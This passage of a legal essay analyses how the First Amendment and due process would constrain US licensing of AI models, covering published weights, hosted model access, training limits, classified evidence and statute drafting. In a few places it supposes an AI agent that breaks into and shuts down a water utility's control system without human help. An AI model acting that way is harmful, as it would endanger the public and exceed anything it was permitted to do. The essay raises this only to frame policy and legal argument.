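An AI developer could bring better evidence, because researchers study published weights to learn how models work and share them so that others can check their results. The Supreme Court may also change the test. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Court in an August petition to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something "without more", and said that the appeals courts now disagree on this.

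Even if weights count as speech, the government might be able to restrict them. It could argue that nobody can take back published weights, so punishing the developer later would not undo the harm. The developer's best reply would be that a Chinese company already gives away an equally dangerous model. A judge following *Karn* would leave that dispute to the president, while one following *Junger* would require the government to show that its restriction still reduced the harm.

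For now, a developer does not need a federal license to publish weights in the United States. The export regulations exempt software that anyone can freely obtain, an exemption that Harvard Law Review links to First Amendment values. The Biden administration's 2025 rule on model weights also did not cover published weights. But the government denied this exemption to encryption software in the 1990s, and it could try to do the same for AI. It is also unclear whether a developer could rely on the exemption if the Commerce Department told it to get a license before it had published anything.

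### Selling access to a hosted model

A customer of a hosted model never receives the weights, so a developer that sells access has a weaker claim to be publishing software. The developer would argue instead that the government was restricting the model's answers.

Courts have only begun to consider whether those answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, said she was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and her decision does not bind other courts.

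A developer could also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show. A company also makes choices when it trains its model to give certain kinds of answers. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether the First Amendment would protect a platform's choices about posts in the same way if the company left them to an AI tool.

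Customers may have the stronger claim. Mark and Scher argue that people who write with a model are speaking through it, even if they cannot fully control the result. Americans also have a right to receive speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected their right to get foreign propaganda in the mail, although the foreigners who wrote it may have had no First Amendment rights.

The government would reply that it is regulating what a product does, and that an AI agent communicates nothing when it shuts down a water utility. The best recent precedent for this reply is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Because about 170 million Americans used the app to speak and listen, the law affected a great deal of speech. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but accepted that Congress was worried about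 China collecting Americans' data, whatever people said on the app. It also stressed that its ruling was narrow.

This reply works well for hacking but less well for biological weapons, where much of the danger comes from what a model tells people. An order to make a model refuse certain questions restricts information because of its content. Courts can still uphold such an order. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, but only after examining the government's reasons closely. An official who withheld a license because of a model's answers about politics would almost certainly lose in court.

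Even a power to see a model can raise speech problems, because the government compels a company to speak when it requires a report. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. Requiring reports on hacking tests or stolen weights is much safer, because those reports cover facts about a product and do not require the company to take a position on a political controversy.

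### Training a model

Training is the easiest of the three activities to regulate. A company training a model is not yet communicating with anyone, so courts would probably treat a limit on computing power as ordinary economic regulation. A developer might cite *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. But that tax singled out the press for no good reason, while Congress could justify a limit on training by citing the danger of the resulting models.

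Restrictions on what researchers may publish are much harder to defend. Mark and Scher consider a law that would let officials classify private AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear secrets, and call it a classic prior restraint. The government would have to meet something close to Justice Stewart's standard for each paper it suppressed. In 1979 a judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after about six months, when similar information appeared elsewhere.

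The constitutionality of the SAFE AI Act's proposed limits on the pace of development could therefore depend on how CAISI wrote them. Courts would probably uphold a cap on computing power, but they might strike down a rule against publishing a more efficient training method.

### Due process and secret evidence

The Fifth Amendment gives companies some protection even if software is not speech. The government may not take away liberty or property without due process, which normally means telling people what they are accused of and letting them respond. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is due by weighing what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake, and the burden a fuller procedure would place on the government.

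A company already selling its model has more to lose than one awaiting its first license, and it may have a stronger legal claim. Mark and Scher expect due process to cause few problems for licensing, but they advise Congress to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

In an emergency, officials can act first and hold a hearing later. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize rotten poultry without a prior hearing because the owner could sue afterward if the city was wrong. A brief shutdown of a dangerous model could be legal for the same reason. That argument weakens the longer the shutdown lasts, and the June export letter set no end date. The Cato Institute objects that the government relied on verbal evidence against Anthropic, with no report of an expert evaluation.

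Congress exempted most export decisions from the usual court review, but companies can still raise constitutional claims. Both sides accepted this in *Karn*, where a similar exemption applied. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is the most useful modern example. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the company should have had a chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but had no right to see the classified evidence.

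A rule like that could keep an AI developer from seeing much of the evidence it needs to answer, since the NSA's tests and the weaknesses of a water utility's control system would probably be classified. A judge could read the evidence privately, but nobody would be there to point out technical mistakes in it. In the TikTok case, the government gave the Supreme Court classified material that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The Court decided the case without using that material, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote a separate opinion approving of that choice. Congress could let lawyers and engineers with security clearances examine the evidence for the developer. This should be practical because developers already work with the government on classified tests.

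### Drafting a statute that could survive

The wording of the safety standard may matter most. The encryption rules let officials refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which the *Bernstein* majority considered little better than no limit. New Jersey's gun law fared better against a vagueness challenge because it names the kind of file it covers and what the file must be able to do. A law covering models that can break into a control system without human help would be easier to defend than one covering "unacceptably dangerous" models. Congress could also forbid officials to consider political views expressed in a model's output, and exempt research papers and source code.

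The statute should also have a deadline that officials cannot extend by passing the file to someone else. In *Freedman*, the Court proposed that distributors submit their films early enough for any lawsuit to finish before opening night. A developer could likewise submit a nearly finished model a month or two before its planned launch, so that the tests are not rushed. Officials would then have to approve the model or go to court by a fixed date.

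Requiring the government to win in court before every restriction would be safest constitutionally, but it could be too slow in a case like the water utility example. An emergency order that lapses within days unless a judge extends it would still come close to meeting *Freedman*'s requirements. A 45-day order with almost no court review, like the one in the July FRONTIER Act, would be at greater risk of being struck down, especially if the developer wanted to publish the model's weights.

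Congress should put its rules on published weights, hosted access and training in separate sections, and state that each remains in force if a court strikes down another. In *Bernstein*, the government asked the court to save the parts of its encryption rules that did not concern source code. The judges refused because the parts shared the same definitions, and separating them would have meant rewriting the rules line by line. If Congress used one definition of "release" for all three sections, a developer that won the right to publish its weights might also invalidate the review of hosted models, which the government could probably have defended.
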